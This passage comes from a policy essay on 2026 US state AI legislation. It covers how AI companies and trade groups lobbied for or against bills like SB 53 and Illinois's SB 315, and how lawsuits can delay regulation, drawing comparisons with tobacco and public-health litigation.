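OpenAI's position has moved the most. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, it wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws". By September 2026, its head of global affairs had written that OpenAI supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). However, the Future of Life Institute still listed OpenAI as having no public position on SB 53 two months after the governor signed it. The support for SB 315 is easier to confirm, because Dougherty reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, including its audit requirement, while legislators were considering it.

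The same companies have also lobbied for weaker rules. In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

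A company can also support one state law to limit the next one. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI urged states to keep to three elements: published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and audits. It also warned against "policy creep". Tobacco companies likewise preferred modest statewide smoking laws to stricter city ones. OpenAI differs in that it later wrote that harmonised laws should not be frozen, and endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to back. But it announced the endorsements after the legislature had passed the bills, when it had little to lose.

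Trade groups make it harder to tell where a company stands. The California State Assembly lists the Chamber of Progress as opposing SB 53 and TechNet as opposing it unless amended. TechNet, which represents Google among others, also objected that Illinois's SB 315 would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. If anyone sues over the Illinois audits, a trade group is a likely plaintiff, as trade groups were in New York's calorie and soda cases. That would allow a company to praise the law publicly while its association challenged it.

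On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. So far these are only statements, and a company that supports a joint slowdown gives up nothing until its rivals slow down too.

### Lawsuits as a check on government

A constitutional limit does little good unless someone can enforce it, and often only the regulated company has both the money and the legal right to sue. Eight of the health rules compared in the previous section reached a court, and companies won at least one ruling against six of them. Those are prominent cases and may not be typical, but companies would not have won so often if their suits had been hopeless.

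Some of the suits led to better law. A judge explained what was wrong with New York City's first calorie-labeling rule, and four months later the city had a version that held up in court. Health groups also benefit from court review. In California, one got a court to strike down the penalty that had discouraged cities from testing the state's ban on soda taxes.

In other suits, the ruling did far more damage than the legal defect it identified. The FDA may well have exceeded its powers by writing 11 warnings when Congress had listed nine, but the two extra labels hardly threatened anyone's liberty, and the ruling has helped keep pictorial warnings off American cigarette packs.

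In Australia and Scotland the courts found nothing unlawful. Australia's High Court ruled before the packs had to change, and the law stayed in force during the arbitration and trade cases, so the litigation didn't delay it. Scotland waited five years to bring its law into force, and about 780 people may have died as a result. Judges can find bad drafting just as well while a law is in force, so the argument for litigation mostly supports letting courts rule on a law, and much less suspending it until they do. The exception is a law that stops people from speaking, because winning later can't make up for the months when they couldn't speak.

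### Signs of a suit for delay

Nobody outside a company can see its motive, but its conduct in a case offers some evidence:

| Sign | Suggests delay | Suggests a good-faith challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company waits a year or more and files days before the law starts | It files soon after the law or the final rules appear |
| Relief | It asks the court to stop the whole law for everyone | It attacks particular clauses and asks only for itself |
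| Evidence | It makes general claims about the industry | It shows specific harm, under seal if necessary |
| Pace | It seeks extensions and saves claims for a second suit | It asks for a quick final ruling |
| A narrower rule | It finds new objections | It drops or trims its case |

By these signs, xAI's record is mixed. It waited 15 months to sue California and then offered only general evidence about its trade secrets. But it has published a training-data summary and kept litigating while the law stayed in force, so it presumably wants to win the case or set a precedent. In Minnesota it sued late but asked the judge to stop enforcement only against itself. Colorado is a clearer test, because the state has replaced the Act xAI challenged with a much lighter law. If xAI drops its case or narrows it to a few remaining provisions after the final rules appear, its original complaint will look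 more sincere.

The health cases, too, are mixed on whether the companies' objections were real. Philip Morris had asked the FDA for nine warnings during the consultation, which suggests that it did object to the number. But New York's restaurants sued again after the city fixed the defect they had complained about.

Each sign can mislead. A company may file late because it was waiting for detailed rules, and a judge may dismiss an early suit as premature. Lawyers will also learn which conduct looks bad and avoid it. American law gives the signs limited weight because the Constitution protects the right to go to court. The Supreme Court held in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), an antitrust case, that a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, whatever the motive behind it. The signs are more useful when a judge is deciding whether to suspend a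 law, because the judge can hold an avoidable last-minute filing against the company, as the Minnesota judge did.

### A year in court and a year in AI

A cigarette warning that takes effect five years late can still work because cigarettes will have changed little, but a late AI rule may take effect after the models it was written for have gone out of use. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in early September 2026, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had published tests of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

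California's training-data case took almost 11 months from xAI's complaint to the appeal hearing. If the trend that the institute measured in February held, the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete would have grown almost fivefold in length over that time. Developers may have released several models in the meantime, and nobody can withdraw a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Delay may also be worth more to a developer than the money it saves each month, if a few months without a safety check help the developer get ahead of a rival.

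Fast progress is also a reason for caution about early rules, since a court that suspends a badly aimed rule may do little harm. Legislatures have also caused more delay so far than courts have. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin almost 18 months after the governor signed SB 315, and on the same trend, hacking tasks would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Minnesota's ban has been suspended for only two months. A state worried about delay should consider its own start dates as well as the risk of lawsuits from companies.

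### Suits against the companies

AI companies were also defendants in 2026. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public agreement to slow down broke antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). If they win, companies that want a joint slowdown will have more reason to ask for a law that requires one.

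On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop those four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the unfair competition law that California would probably use to enforce AB 2013. This is a lot to ask of one state judge, but suits against an industry can succeed where regulation has stalled. In 1998, two years before the FDA lost its first tobacco rule, the largest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states, accepting limits on their advertising and agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years.
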